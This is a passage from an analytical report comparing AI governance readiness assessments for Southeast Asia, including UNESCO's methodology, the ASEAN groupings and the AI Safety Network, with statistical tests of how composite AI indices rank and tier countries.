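UNESCO developed its Readiness Assessment Methodology to help governments apply its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The Star's *Laos reveals AI ethics readiness strategies* (2026) lists the methodology's five dimensions as law and regulation, society and culture, science and education, economic and technological capacity, and technical infrastructure. Its scope is wider than AI safety and wider than that of the ASEAN questions, which hardly cover culture.

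This is only partly self-assessment, because governments share the work with others. According to UNESCO (2026), it developed India's report in partnership with the government's IndiaAI Mission, with a law firm, Ikigai Law, as the implementing partner and support from an American foundation. An official who wanted to hide a weakness would have to conceal it from several other people, though a government that is a partner can still influence how the report describes it.

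UNESCO's questionnaire leads to a report with recommendations for one country, and UNESCO does not combine the answers into a rank. The Vientiane Times describes the Lao report as a tool for aligning AI development with national priorities, such as reducing inequality and improving public services. Those priorities differ between countries, so a common scale would serve this purpose poorly. UNESCO also probably has little wish to rank governments publicly, since they are its members.

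At least five Southeast Asian countries had completed the assessment by late 2026:

- Indonesia, in 2024.
- Cambodia, whose report is dated 2025. According to OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), the country was working on data protection, cybersecurity and AI ethics guidelines but had no final national AI strategy.
- The Philippines, whose findings UNESCO presented in November 2025.
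- Laos, which released its first report in January 2026.
- Vietnam, whose report BIIA's *Viet Nam Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* announces without giving a date.

People still compare countries even when an assessment doesn't rank them. Mark Manantan, the UNESCO expert who presented the Philippine findings, told BusinessWorld that the country was "kind of left behind" its neighbours, though improving (*PHL has yet to have its house in order for AI adoption*, 2025). This is one person's impression, and he may have meant the adoption of AI more than rules. But he had studied the country closely, and his remark fits the Philippines' low GIRAI score better than its high governance score in the Oxford Insights index.

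### Governments as their own examiners

The case for self-assessment is that officials know things outsiders learn late or never, such as how many people work in a ministry's AI unit, whether a draft law has cabinet support and which agency is refusing to share data. A government may also be more willing to act on its own diagnosis than on a bad rank from a foreign think tank. Cambodia offers modest support for this, since its national contact point submitted the UNESCO report to the OECD's policy database, where the summary openly mentions the missing strategy and fragmented institutions.

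However, the ASEAN scoring key makes poor use of what officials know. On most questions, the middle answer is for inconclusive evidence in the "available source documents". That suits a consultant doing desk research. But an official who is asked whether the national AI agency has a budget should be able to find out, and so has no good reason to choose the middle answer and receive half marks.

The more familiar objection is that governments grade themselves. The ministry that fills in the form will often have written the strategy, so it would be judging its own work, on questions as loose as whether an agency has "bureaucratic legitimacy". It may be tempted to score too high, but a government that hopes for foreign help with training or infrastructure could gain from looking less ready than it is. As long as the answers stay private, nobody can tell whether the scores are too high or too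 low.

Publishing each answer with its evidence, such as a budget line, a decree or a link to a risk assessment, would solve much of this. Outsiders could then check the answers against other work on the same countries, such as the review by Chua and colleagues, which covered all the ASEAN members without asking governments to score themselves. But a ministry would have more reason to round up a score of 10.5 if its neighbours could see the result.

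## How reviewers group the Southeast Asian countries

In August 2025, Chua and colleagues sorted the eleven countries of Southeast Asia into two groups. They consider Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines relatively more mature in AI safety governance, and find less developed frameworks in Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste. The OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era*, a chapter in a review of digital trade, sorts ten of the same countries into four levels as of December 2025. It ranks Singapore, Vietnam and Malaysia above the other three countries in the more mature group. Both teams looked at much the same strategies and guidelines, so most of the disagreement comes from how they define a level.

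### Six roundtables

AI Safety Asia held six roundtables between September 2024 and March 2025, with 29 invited panelists and more than 1,000 participants. The panelists came from government, business, universities and civil society, and the organisers invited at least one expert for each country. Chua and colleagues added desk research up to June 2025 and sent each country profile to the panelists for review.

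This method picks up problems that a search of public records would probably miss. Some panelists said two Thai agencies seemed to be drafting AI rules without consulting each other. Others complained that Philippine consultations were either too rushed, with ten days for public comment, or too long and unstructured to produce a clear result.

A weakness of the review stage is that some speakers checked the profile of their own government's policy, since the speakers included officials from Singapore, the Philippines and Cambodia. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that civil society speakers mostly discussed government policy and said little about their own sector's work, possibly because officials were on the panel.

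Countries also got unequal amounts of time. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore each had a whole session. Malaysia and Thailand shared one; Brunei, Laos and Vietnam shared another; and Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste shared a third. Chua and colleagues explain that this reflected how mature the countries' policies were, and admit that some countries may have received less attention as a result. The reasoning is partly circular, because the organisers gave more time to countries they already thought were ahead, and reviewers tend to find more policy in countries they spend more time on. Laos and Vietnam each had only a third of a session. The only listed speaker with a post in Laos worked for the UN Development Programme. Vietnam passed a national AI law within a year of its session.

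The profiles also contain some errors. The regional overview lists Timor-Leste among the countries at the 2025 Paris summit, but its own profile says it did not take part. This error doesn't change the grouping, which doesn't depend on summit attendance.

### Six criteria, and why Singapore stands apart

The comparison uses six features of government policy. The last column of this table summarises the evidence in the country profiles.

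| Criterion | What counts | Position in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | A published strategy | All six of the more mature countries |
| Comprehensive hard law | Binding rules for several stages of AI's life cycle, such as development and deployment | None in force; drafts in Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines |
| Comprehensive soft law | Voluntary rules with the same coverage | Singapore, Malaysia and Brunei have general guides; coverage is patchier elsewhere |
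| Generative AI | Rules or guidelines for systems that produce text, images and so on | Singapore and Thailand |
| Research centre | A centre mainly for AI safety governance or responsible AI | Singapore |
| Dedicated body | A government entity specifically for AI policy | Singapore; arguably Malaysia |

The strategy and the voluntary framework decide which group a country joins, and the other four features mainly separate countries within the upper group.

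Chua and colleagues single out Singapore for its generative AI framework, its internationally recognised research centre and its dedicated policy body. The government designated the centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute in 2024. The policy body is the National AI Group, a unit in the digital ministry. Singapore is also the only Southeast Asian country in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

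Other countries in the region have something similar to two of these three features. Thailand published a guideline on generative AI in 2024. Malaysia opened a National AI Office in December 2024 to coordinate policy, although analysts were still unsure whether it would regulate anything. Singapore's lead therefore depends mostly on the research centre and on having all three features at once, not on binding law. Its generative AI framework is voluntary, and its one notable AI-specific statute is a 2024 ban on digitally manipulated content in online election advertising.

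### Counting policy documents

Chua and colleagues also give the number of AI policy documents that AI Safety Asia's observatory has recorded for each of the six countries. Singapore has at least 45 since 2020, followed by the Philippines (23), Indonesia (18), Thailand (17), Vietnam (16) and Malaysia (12).

They warn that the counts include ASEAN documents and policies unrelated to AI safety, and are only meant to illustrate the gap in the region. The counts are a poor guide to maturity. Vietnam and Malaysia have the fewest documents of the six, yet the OECD puts them in its top level with Singapore. The Philippines is second by count partly because several of its agencies publish their own rules. Chua and colleagues treat this as a problem because the rules cover some uses of AI and leave out others. Replacing many such rules with a single law would improve the system but lower the country's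 count.

### Where the OECD draws the line

The OECD describes four levels of AI policy:

- **Beginning discussions:** the country's digital economy plans do not explicitly mention AI, and talks on a strategy are at an early stage.
- **Ongoing discussions:** the plans cover AI, and the government has started work on a strategy but not finished it.
- **Advanced discussions:** the country has a strategy but has not started to implement it, or is in the earlier stages.
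- **Established framework:** the country has built a comprehensive and predictable governance framework on its strategy, using voluntary guidelines, binding law or both.

The disagreement comes from where each review draws the line between the two upper levels. Chua and colleagues accept a country that is "close to adopting" a framework, while the OECD requires the framework to be in place and the strategy under way. Without that allowance, the Philippines would not qualify for Chua's top level, since its profile says it has no single comprehensive framework. Indonesia might not qualify either, because its main instrument is a 2023 circular on AI ethics and its profile describes its governance so far as sector-specific. The top group would then be nearly the same as the OECD's.

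Thailand is the exception. The OECD places it a level below Malaysia, although the two countries look similar on paper. Thailand has a strategy that runs to 2027, voluntary ethics guidelines from 2021 and the guideline on generative AI. Malaysia also has a strategy and voluntary guidelines, but in December 2025 its strategy was about to expire and the successor was still under discussion. The most likely reason for Malaysia's higher placement is coordination, since it has a central AI office and Thailand spreads responsibility across several agencies. But the OECD's definition does not include a central office, so Thailand could reasonably dispute its placement.

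The OECD's top level is also less demanding than it sounds. The OECD assumes in its definition that countries with an established framework "are thus implementing the strategy", and it does not require evidence of inspections, spending or penalties. Malaysia reached the top level with voluntary guidelines.

The two teams also have different purposes. The OECD examines how countries can benefit from AI through trade, so it considers talent, computing power and data alongside ethics. It mentions, for example, that the Philippines' 2025 strategy includes a 26-fold increase in high-performance computing by 2028. Chua's team leaves out measures with a mainly economic purpose. This difference affects the grouping less than one might expect, because both teams treat having a national strategy as a basic requirement, and the strategies are largely economic documents.

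### Policy in each country

This table combines both groupings with the latest policy. Entries without another date describe the position in December 2025.

| Country | Chua and colleagues | OECD | Latest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | More mature, ahead of the rest | Established framework | Voluntary frameworks for traditional and generative AI; a safety institute |
| Vietnam | More mature | Established framework | Law on AI, adopted in late 2025 |
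| Malaysia | More mature | Established framework | Voluntary guidelines (2024); AI standards programme (March 2026); consultation on a binding law (July 2026) |
| Indonesia | More mature | Advanced discussions | Strategy to 2045 and a new national roadmap; ethics circular (2023) |
| Philippines | More mature | Advanced discussions | Updated roadmap (2024) and a new strategy (2025); four AI bills in Congress in mid-2025 |
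| Thailand | More mature | Advanced discussions | Strategy to 2027; voluntary guidelines; draft principles for an AI law |
| Brunei | Less developed | Ongoing discussions | Voluntary guide (April 2025); strategy in preparation |
| Cambodia | Less developed | Ongoing discussions | Draft strategy for 2025–2030, not yet final |
| Laos | Less developed | Ongoing discussions | Strategy in preparation; UNESCO readiness report (January 2026) |
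| Myanmar | Less developed | Beginning discussions | Cybersecurity law (2025); early plans for a strategy |
| Timor-Leste | Less developed | Not covered | General digital strategy to 2032; no AI rules in June 2025 |

Vietnam has changed the most. As of September 2025, no ASEAN member had passed a dedicated, binding AI law (Trajano, 2025). Vietnam passed one a few months later. According to the OECD, the law puts AI development and deployment under a single framework and sorts systems by risk. It borrows from the EU's AI Act but puts more emphasis on national sovereignty and control of data. It also provides for a development fund and a sandbox where companies can test products under supervision. It is unclear whether the state can enforce the law. Panelists at the Vietnamese roundtable had already described a gap between the country's data protection laws and the ability of citizens and businesses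 to use them.

Malaysia is moving in the same direction. *Regional Round-up* (2026), from the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, reports that the government launched its MY-AI Standards in March 2026 and expected to take an AI Governance Bill to Cabinet in June. On 10 July, the National AI Office published a paper setting out the bill's main proposals for comment (Baker McKenzie, *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill*, 2026). Another law firm, Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), explains that the bill would replace voluntary guidelines with legally enforceable duties across the life cycle of an AI system.

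The proposals include a central AI authority that could investigate breaches and enforce the law, according to W.Media's *Malaysia to enact AI law*. Companies would have to report incidents, including near misses, and explain the cause and what they did about it. These powers would settle whether Malaysia's dedicated body can regulate. An assessor would still have trouble scoring the bill at the consultation stage, because AGILE distinguishes a law in preparation from a plan without a public draft, and a paper that describes a bill's contents falls between the two.

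None of the six criteria covers who helps write the rules. Malaysia's AI office runs a policy lab with Google, and panelists urged the country to be cautious with large technology companies. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim appears to share their concern. He said in November 2026 that global technology corporations must not be allowed to dictate how AI develops or how governments govern it (The Star, *Stronger AI safeguards needed*, 2026).

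Brunei's guide offers seven principles and a framework for organisations to apply them. A working group drafted it in about three months, borrowing heavily from ASEAN's guide. Panelists defended the borrowing as an advantage of starting late, because a small government can adapt what others have tested. Brunei can also therefore earn the same mark as a country that spent years on its own framework.

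Cambodia opened a consultation on its draft strategy in June 2025. The draft has 41 measures under six priorities, one of which is ethical and responsible AI. In Laos, the technology ministry is leading work on a strategy. The OECD also notes a project with China to build the country's first large AI system. That system could be running before Laos has any rules for it.

### Placements that no longer hold

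Vietnam's law undermines the description of Singapore as the one country that stands apart, because Vietnam now meets the criterion on comprehensive hard law and Singapore does not. Singapore still has the stronger research centre and more experience of testing AI systems. The criteria have no weights, so which country is ahead depends on whether one values a binding law or technical capacity more. Vietnam has taken a different route from Singapore and no longer fits the label "fast follower", which Chua and colleagues give to the other five countries in the upper group.

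Brunei already fit poorly in the lower group when the study came out. That group consists of countries with no national strategy and only limited steps towards regulation, but Brunei had released a general voluntary guide four months earlier and was ahead of the Philippines on soft law. It belongs in the lower group only because it has no strategy, and should move up once it publishes one.

A final AI strategy would be enough to move Cambodia or Laos up a level on the OECD's scale. To move up in the other grouping, they would also need to have a comprehensive voluntary framework or be close to adopting one, and in mid-2025 neither country had any AI-specific rules, binding or voluntary.

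The Philippines has the weakest claim to a place in the upper group. It qualifies only on a generous reading of "close to adopting", and the four bills in Congress were for binding law, which is a separate criterion. But moving it down would be odd, since it has a strategy, a research centre and rules on AI in election campaigns. A middle group for countries that meet one of the two main conditions would suit both the Philippines and Brunei better.

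### Why one score for the region would mislead

It would be easy to turn the OECD's four levels into numbers from 1 to 4 and average them. Three countries are at level 4, three at level 3, three at level 2 and one at level 1:

(3 × 4 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 1) / 10 = 2.8

Rounded, that average puts the region at level 3, where countries have adopted a national AI strategy, but four of the ten have not adopted one. Adding Timor-Leste at level 1 would lower the average to about 2.6, even though no policy would have changed. Averaging also treats the levels as evenly spaced, and there is no reason to think moving from talks to a strategy is as hard as moving from a strategy to a working framework.

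Averages of capacity are worse, because Singapore is so far ahead of the other countries. The OECD reports 3.5 AI professionals per 1,000 workers in Singapore, 0.5 in Malaysia, and roughly 0.2 in each of Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. The average of the six is 0.8, which is higher than the figure for any country except Singapore. If the average were weighted by population, Singapore would barely affect the score, and Indonesia would have 40% of the weight because it has about 280 million of the region's 700 million people.

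A country can also score low on AI governance in a regional ranking because it has sensibly put other needs first. Chua and colleagues cite a UN estimate that 48% of people in Timor-Leste are poor when health, education and living standards are taken into account, compared with about 4% in Indonesia and the Philippines. Panelists thought Timor-Leste should deal with digital literacy, data protection and cybersecurity before complex AI rules.

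A reviewer could instead score ASEAN as an organisation. It has a 2024 guide to AI governance, a 2025 expansion covering generative AI, a working group led by Singapore, and the roadmap with its self-assessment tiers. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* notes that both versions of the guide are voluntary, have no enforcement mechanism and do not override national law, in line with ASEAN's policy of non-interference. AGILE counts the EU's AI Act as national law in member states, but an index has no reason to treat the ASEAN guide the same way in Laos, where nobody has to obey it.

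ASEAN also works by consensus, so a joint text includes only what every member will accept, and a government that wants stricter rules has to pass them itself. Differences in readiness can slow even economic agreements. Chua and colleagues cite reports that uneven understanding has delayed negotiations on a regional digital economy agreement, which includes provisions on AI standards.

Myanmar is the clearest case against a regional score. It is in a civil war, and panelists called it a "risk-critical" setting for AI. In 2025 the military government passed a cybersecurity law that some analysts think gives it excessive powers. Critics also say it uses the Safe City project, a network of cameras with facial and number plate recognition, to identify dissidents. An index that credits general cybersecurity laws, as the *Global Index for AI Safety* does, could give Myanmar points for the law but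 would have no way to subtract any for how the government uses the cameras. In most of the region, the main question is whether the government can protect people from AI systems, but people in Myanmar also need protection from the government's own use of them. Averaging Myanmar's score with Singapore's would hide this difference.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

National scores also leave out what countries do together. On 26 October 2025, at a summit in Kuala Lumpur, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network, also known as ASEAN AI SAFE. The declaration affirms a shared interest in the potential of AI "while mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025). Malaysia proposed the network and made it one of its economic priorities as ASEAN's chair that year.

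The ASEAN AI Safety Network is voluntary (Digital Policy Alert, *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*). Its planned work includes research, training, sharing good practice and cooperation with companies and foreign partners (US-ASEAN Business Council, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026*, 2025). It is meant to support ASEAN's existing working group and meetings of senior digital officials (CADE, *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*). In January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur*, 2026).

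A national index could handle the network in several ways, but none works well. Ignoring it would leave out a real institution. Crediting every member would reward Myanmar as much as Malaysia, because a Digital Policy Alert entry, *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network*, lists all ten countries as implementers. (Timor-Leste, which was due to join ASEAN that month, is not listed.) Crediting only Malaysia, as the host, would count the location of an office as a national safety policy.

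The difficulty will grow if the region divides the work as Chua and colleagues recommend, with higher-capacity countries such as Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines leading on safety research and the others reusing the results. Some of this already happens. Singapore publishes its testing tools as open-source software, and in early 2025 it worked with Japan to test language models' safeguards in languages other than English. A Cambodian non-profit is building an open Khmer-language model with AI Singapore, a national research programme. If Cambodia relied on shared tests, it would still get no credit for having its own research centre, though building one might be a poor use of its money.

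They similarly recommend that ASEAN develop a common position on catastrophic risks so that national governments can focus on more immediate problems. Any government that followed this advice would still appear to have no strategy under the existential safety pillar of the *Global Index for AI Safety*.

For now, the network deserves only modest credit, because a declaration and a planned secretariat don't show whether it has staff and a budget or whether members use its work. Its progress will also depend on who chairs ASEAN, because the chair changes every year and each government brings its own agenda. Philippine politicians said in 2024 that they would use their country's turn in 2026 to propose a regional framework based on their draft law. Singapore is next, in 2027. Its plans include shared AI tools, easier movement of data across borders and more use of AI by small businesses (Baharudin,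 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*).

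## Statistical tests of ranks and tiers

Less than a point separates the Philippines, Vietnam and Indonesia in the Oxford Insights index. Their order means little if other reasonable choices of weights, scaling method or treatment of missing data would move the scores by as much. Statisticians have standard ways to test this, but few publishers of AI indices seem to use them.

### Ranks as ranges

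The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), recommends two checks. Uncertainty analysis measures how much scores and ranks vary when an analyst changes several choices together. Sensitivity analysis identifies which choice causes most of the variation. The analyst varies the set of indicators, the estimates for missing data, the method of putting indicators on a common scale, the weights and the method of averaging, then publishes each country's rank with the range found across these variations.

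The Global Innovation Index, which covers 139 economies, has had this check every year for 15 years. *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the index 5,000 times. Each run used new pillar weights, drawn at random within set limits, along with one of three treatments of missing data and one of two kinds of average. The audit then reported the range that contained 90% of each economy's ranks.

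The range of ranks was less than ten places wide for 85 economies but more than 20 for seven. Brunei ranked 88th with a range 33 places wide, so its exact position is not very informative. Most of the economies with unstable ranks had a lot of missing data. In editions up to 2016, more than 40 economies had ranges over 20 places wide. That number fell after the publisher began requiring economies to have at least 66% of the data in each half of the index. Lagüera González and colleagues warn readers to check the ranges before concluding that an economy has risen or fallen since the previous year.

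Tests that vary an index's weights can't detect a wrong entry or a bad concept. If someone ran the *Global Index for AI Safety* 5,000 times with different weights, Argentina would still get credit for its crime-prediction unit in every run.

### Checks on AI indices

The method appendices of Zeng and colleagues' AGILE and of the *Global Index for AI Safety* give sources and scoring rules but no test of this kind. The omission matters most at the top of AGILE's ranking, where China leads the United States by 70.1 points to 69.9, according to Levy Yeyati, and the United Kingdom is fifth with 67.6. The United States may have lost 0.6 points over the repeal of Executive Order 14110. That is three times China's lead, so one coding decision could have determined which country came first.

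*Measuring What Matters* includes a sensitivity analysis, but it scores AI providers rather than countries. Outside researchers Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) tested a country ranking, the 2023 Global AI Index, in detail in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*. In this index, the news company Tortoise Media ranks 62 countries by AI capacity, using seven criteria with weights from 26% for research down to 4% for government strategy.

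Moving one percentage point of weight from "operating environment" to "infrastructure" made Canada and South Korea, ranked fifth and sixth, swap places. Campello's team then drew all the weights at random many times and built a new ranking from the results. With plain weighted averages, the United States, China and Singapore kept the first three places, but the United Kingdom fell from fourth to seventh, and Israel and Switzerland dropped out of the top ten. About three in ten pairs of countries changed order. This is a harsh test because some of the random weightings base most of the score on a minor criterion, which no assessor would do. The one-point shift is more worrying because nobody could show that infrastructure should get 11% rather than 12%.

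Campello and colleagues also found that countries strong in research tend to be strong in commercial ventures (correlation of 0.86) and development (0.85). These three criteria carry 64% of the weight, so the index may count the same strength more than once. Campello and colleagues would reduce the influence of overlapping criteria. The OECD is more cautious, because two indicators can move together and still measure different things that matter to an assessor.

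Publishers in neighbouring fields do more testing. The JRC has audited the Network Readiness Index, which covers digital technology, five times. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Blavatnik Index of Public Administration* comes with tests that each change one methodological choice, one of which uses only indicators with nearly complete data. Members of the UN's telecommunications agency agreed to publish their ICT Development Index without ranks, which avoids the problem of unstable ranks, so the JRC's audit of that index covers only scores.

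### Scores that depend on the other countries

Under AGILE's basic formula for statistics, a country with a raw value of 60 scores 75 if the mean is 40 and the standard deviation is 20:

25 × (60 − 40) / 20 + 50 = 75

Other countries then improve, and the mean rises to 50 while the standard deviation stays the same:

25 × (60 − 50) / 20 + 50 = 62.5

The country has lost 12.5 points without doing anything worse. It would also lose points if the assessor added stronger countries to the sample. If every country doubled its raw value, the mean and standard deviation would double too, so no score would change.

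A score of this kind therefore gives a country's position within one group in one year. It doesn't show that the country has reached a particular level of maturity, because the formula doesn't specify what a country must have to score 75. The cut-off at 100 also hides differences among leaders. With a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, raw values of 80 and 200 both score 100.

One alternative the OECD describes is to measure distance from a fixed target. With a target of 80, the country in the example would score 75% in both years. The assessor would then have to defend the target, which is difficult for measures like the number of AI patents but easier for laws and institutions. AGILE's yes-or-no items do have a fixed meaning, since 100 points for a comprehensive law always requires a law in force.

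### Filling gaps from a country's other scores

When Zeng's team has no figure from the previous year, it gives a missing item the score of the rest of its indicator, a missing indicator the score of its dimension, and a missing dimension the score of its pillar.

Suppose a dimension has three indicators, and a country scores 80 and 60 on two of them but has no data for the third. If the team fills the gap with 70, the average of the other two, the dimension also scores 70. Leaving the indicator out gives the same score, which is why Lagüera González and colleagues call ignoring a gap "shadow" imputation.

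The estimate does no harm if the country would have scored about 70. If it would have scored 10, the dimension score should be 50, and the estimate has raised it by 20 points. These errors may not cancel out, because governments may fail to publish data on areas where they perform poorly. The OECD notes that no statistical test can show whether data are missing for that reason. It quotes the statisticians Dempster and Rubin, who called imputation "both seductive and dangerous" because a complete table makes it easy to forget which numbers are estimates.

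### Two countries and three methods

Weights and averaging methods can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on the data. Suppose country A scores 92 for its laws and 30 for its capacity to apply them, while country B scores 58 for both. The table applies AGILE's cut-offs, which put scores above 60 in Tier 1 and scores from 50 to 60 in Tier 2.

| Method | Country A | Country B | First place |
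|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 61 (Tier 1) | 58 (Tier 2) | A |
| Geometric mean | 52.5 (Tier 2) | 58 (Tier 2) | B |
| 40% laws, 60% capacity | 54.8 (Tier 2) | 58 (Tier 2) | B |

The geometric mean, √(92 × 30) for country A, lowers A's score because its two component scores are so uneven. Under weighted averages, B scores 58 whatever the weights, so A leads whenever laws count for more than about 45% of the total. A reaches Tier 1 when they count for more than about 48% and falls to Tier 3 when they count for less than 32%.

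A small version of the JRC's test shows how to report this. The weight on laws varies evenly between 40% and 60%, and half of the runs use an ordinary weighted average while the other half use a geometric one. Country A comes first in about 40% of runs and reaches Tier 1 in about 29%. An assessor who published only the plain average would present A as a Tier 1 country, even though most runs place it in a different tier.

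The choice of method also affects which scores governments have reason to improve. Under the plain average, country A gains four points whether it adds eight points to its score for laws or for capacity. Under the geometric mean, eight more points for laws add only 2.2 to the total, while eight more for capacity add 6.6. An assessor who thinks that laws are of little use without an agency to enforce them should prefer the geometric mean. The plain average makes more sense if a country's strength in one area can make up for weakness in the other.

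### Large and small gaps between neighbours

Score gaps between adjacent ranks are seldom equal. In the *Global Index for AI Safety*, the Netherlands is 12th with 40.2 points and Argentina is 13th with 27.9. That gap of 12.3 points is larger than the 12.1 points between Argentina and last-placed Peru, 27 places lower.

Among those 28 countries, consecutive ranks are on average only 0.45 of a point apart. Italy, India and Russia rank 14th, 15th and 16th with 27.7, 27.5 and 27.4 points. The width of their ranges can't be known without a sensitivity test, but a half-point revision would be enough to reorder all three.

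The large gap doesn't depend on the doubtful Argentine entry. If Argentina lost its credit for the crime-prediction unit, the gap would lie between the Netherlands and Italy and grow slightly, to 12.5 points. The gap may exaggerate the difference in policy, because the index scores institutions and laws only as present or absent. If the pillars have equal weight, one entry can be worth 8 or 17 points, and steps of that size produce gaps by themselves.

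### Four ways to draw a tier

An assessor can divide countries into tiers by setting fixed cut-offs, as in AGILE and the ASEAN scoring method, or by looking for natural gaps in the scores. Clustering uses an algorithm to set the boundaries. In k-means, the most common version, the analyst chooses the number of groups. The algorithm places a centre for each group, assigns every country to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

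Some publishers divide the ranking into equal parts. According to the Portulans Institute, the Latin American AI index sorts countries into thirds by total score. The table shows all four methods applied to the 40 scores in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which has no tiers.

| Method | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-offs at 60 and 50 | 7 countries | France alone | 32 countries |
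| Thirds of the ranking | 13 countries, including Argentina | 13 countries | 14 countries |
| Largest gap | 12 countries | None | 28 countries |
| K-means with three groups | 7 countries | 5 countries, France to the Netherlands | 28 countries |

AGILE's cut-offs work badly here. They put Germany (49.4) and Australia (49.3) in the same tier as Peru (15.8) but in a different tier from France, which scored only about five points higher than they did. Dividing the ranking into thirds is worse still, since it puts Argentina in the top tier with the United States but excludes Italy, which scored 0.2 points less than Argentina. K-means and splitting at the largest gap produce the same bottom group, which makes that boundary more convincing.

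One advantage of fixed cut-offs is that a government knows in advance what total it needs. When gaps or clusters in the scores set the tiers, a country can change tier because other countries' scores changed. K-means also produces as many groups as the analyst requests, even if the scores are spread evenly.

Clustering can also use scores on each dimension to group countries with similar profiles. *Clusters*, a web project at the University of California, Los Angeles, applied k-means to ten dimensions of the Oxford Insights index and settled on three groups, which corresponded to high, medium and low performers. The middle group was strong in some dimensions and weak in others. The project attributes regional patterns in the groups to differences in governance and coordination, but k-means only identifies which countries have similar scores, not the causes of the similarity.

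### Income and AGILE scores

Zeng and colleagues find that richer countries generally score higher in AGILE, with exceptions in both directions. They give average pillar scores for high-income countries and for upper-middle-income and lower-middle-income countries combined. The totals in the last row are plain averages of the four pillar scores.

| Pillar | High-income | Middle-income | Difference |
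|---|---|---|---|
| AI development level | 48 | 24 | +24 |
| Governance environment | 71 | 72 | −1 |
| Governance instruments | 58 | 38 | +20 |
| Governance effectiveness | 43 | 46 | −3 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | +10 |

The average high-income country would be in Tier 2 and the average middle-income country, ten points lower, in Tier 3. But six of those points come from the development pillar, which covers areas such as private investment and supercomputers. Without that pillar, the difference would be 5.3 points. Middle-income countries score slightly higher on the governance environment and effectiveness, which Zeng's team attributes to fewer recorded AI risks and wider public acceptance of AI.

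Levy Yeyati estimated the relationship by regression. A doubling of income per head goes with about 2.2 more points in AGILE, and Latin American and Caribbean countries score about ten points lower than others with the same income. Income and region together explain about a third of the variation, so AGILE is not just a measure of wealth. (In a separate comparison, Levy Yeyati's notes count 78 AGILE countries, though the index covers only 40, so the estimates deserve some caution.)

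The correlation may arise because rich governments can afford specialist staff and new agencies, which would improve their governance, or because the index rewards activity that comes with wealth, whatever the quality of the rules. The OECD recommends removing any measure of national income from an index before comparing the index with income, since otherwise the analyst is partly correlating income with itself. AGILE's investment and computing indicators do not measure income, but they are close enough to it that comparing income with the governance instruments pillar would be fairer than comparing it with the total score.

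### When indices agree

Levy Yeyati finds an average correlation of 0.33 between seven indices, but the correlations vary widely between pairs. The Oxford Insights and International Monetary Fund (IMF) indices correlate at 0.93, and Tortoise's and Stanford's at 0.88. AGILE's correlation is 0.72 with the IMF index and 0.50 with Oxford's. Tortoise's index is almost uncorrelated with the OECD's measure of digital development (0.05).

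Indices can agree closely for reasons other than accurate measurement. Income and region explain 39% of the variation in Oxford scores and 43% in IMF scores. If nothing else linked the two indices, their correlation would be roughly √0.39 × √0.43, or 0.41. The rest of the correlation must come from something else they share, including data about government in general. The Portulans Institute lists government effectiveness and the quality of online public services among the indicators in both the IMF index and Oxford's 2024 edition. A well-run state can therefore do well in both for reasons other than its AI policy.

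Agreement is better evidence when the assessors work from different sources. Levy Yeyati also compared the governance components of several indices and found that governance scores in the human-rights index GIRAI, which relies on country researchers, correlate at 0.79 with Oxford's and 0.78 with the IMF's. This suggests that the three measure something in common, though it could still be income or general state capacity. These correlations are hard to reconcile with Levy Yeyati's statement that GIRAI's totals barely correlate with the other indices. If the correlations for the totals contain an error, the average of 0.33 may be too low.

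AGILE's pillar on governance instruments correlates at only 0.15 with Oxford's governance component and 0.31 with the IMF's, but at 0.73 with Tortoise's government strategy scores. It therefore seems to measure how much AI policy a government has produced more than how well the state works, which fits Ireland's high score in the Oxford index and weak result in AGILE. AGILE's small sample may also lower the correlations, because it leaves out most poor countries, where weak government and weak AI policy probably occur together.

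Scores on AGILE's governance pillars are also poorly correlated with one another. The instruments pillar correlates at 0.29 with the effectiveness pillar and at −0.34 with the environment pillar, so countries with more AI policy tend to score somewhat lower on environment. One likely reason is that the environment pillar deducts points for AI incidents, which are common where people use AI heavily. In the Global Innovation Index, by contrast, a single underlying factor accounts for 80% of the variation in the five input pillars. Each AGILE pillar may measure something worthwhile, but the total can't be read as a measure of a single quality, so the separate pillar scores are more informative.

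Assessors may be measuring different things on purpose, so low agreement doesn't prove that an index is wrong. Correlation also ignores the level of the scores, so countries can be in the wrong tiers even when agreement is high. If one assessor gave every country 20 points more than another, their scores would correlate perfectly, but a country scored 45 by one and 65 by the other would be in AGILE's bottom tier by the first score and its top tier by the second.

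Few studies seem to compare AI indices directly with measures of general state capacity. The Blavatnik index, which covers about 120 countries, would make such a comparison possible. If Oxford's governance scores followed it almost exactly, they would add little to what people already know about how well each country is run. The countries that departed most from the pattern would then be the ones to study, because their AI policy would be much stronger or weaker than expected from the general quality of their government.

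## Whether a higher rank means better policy

A country could keep a high rank under every reasonable set of weights and still have poor AI policy. Judging whether a high score goes with good policy requires checking what the indicators record and what happens to laws and institutions after they have earned a country points.

### Four tests of a policy

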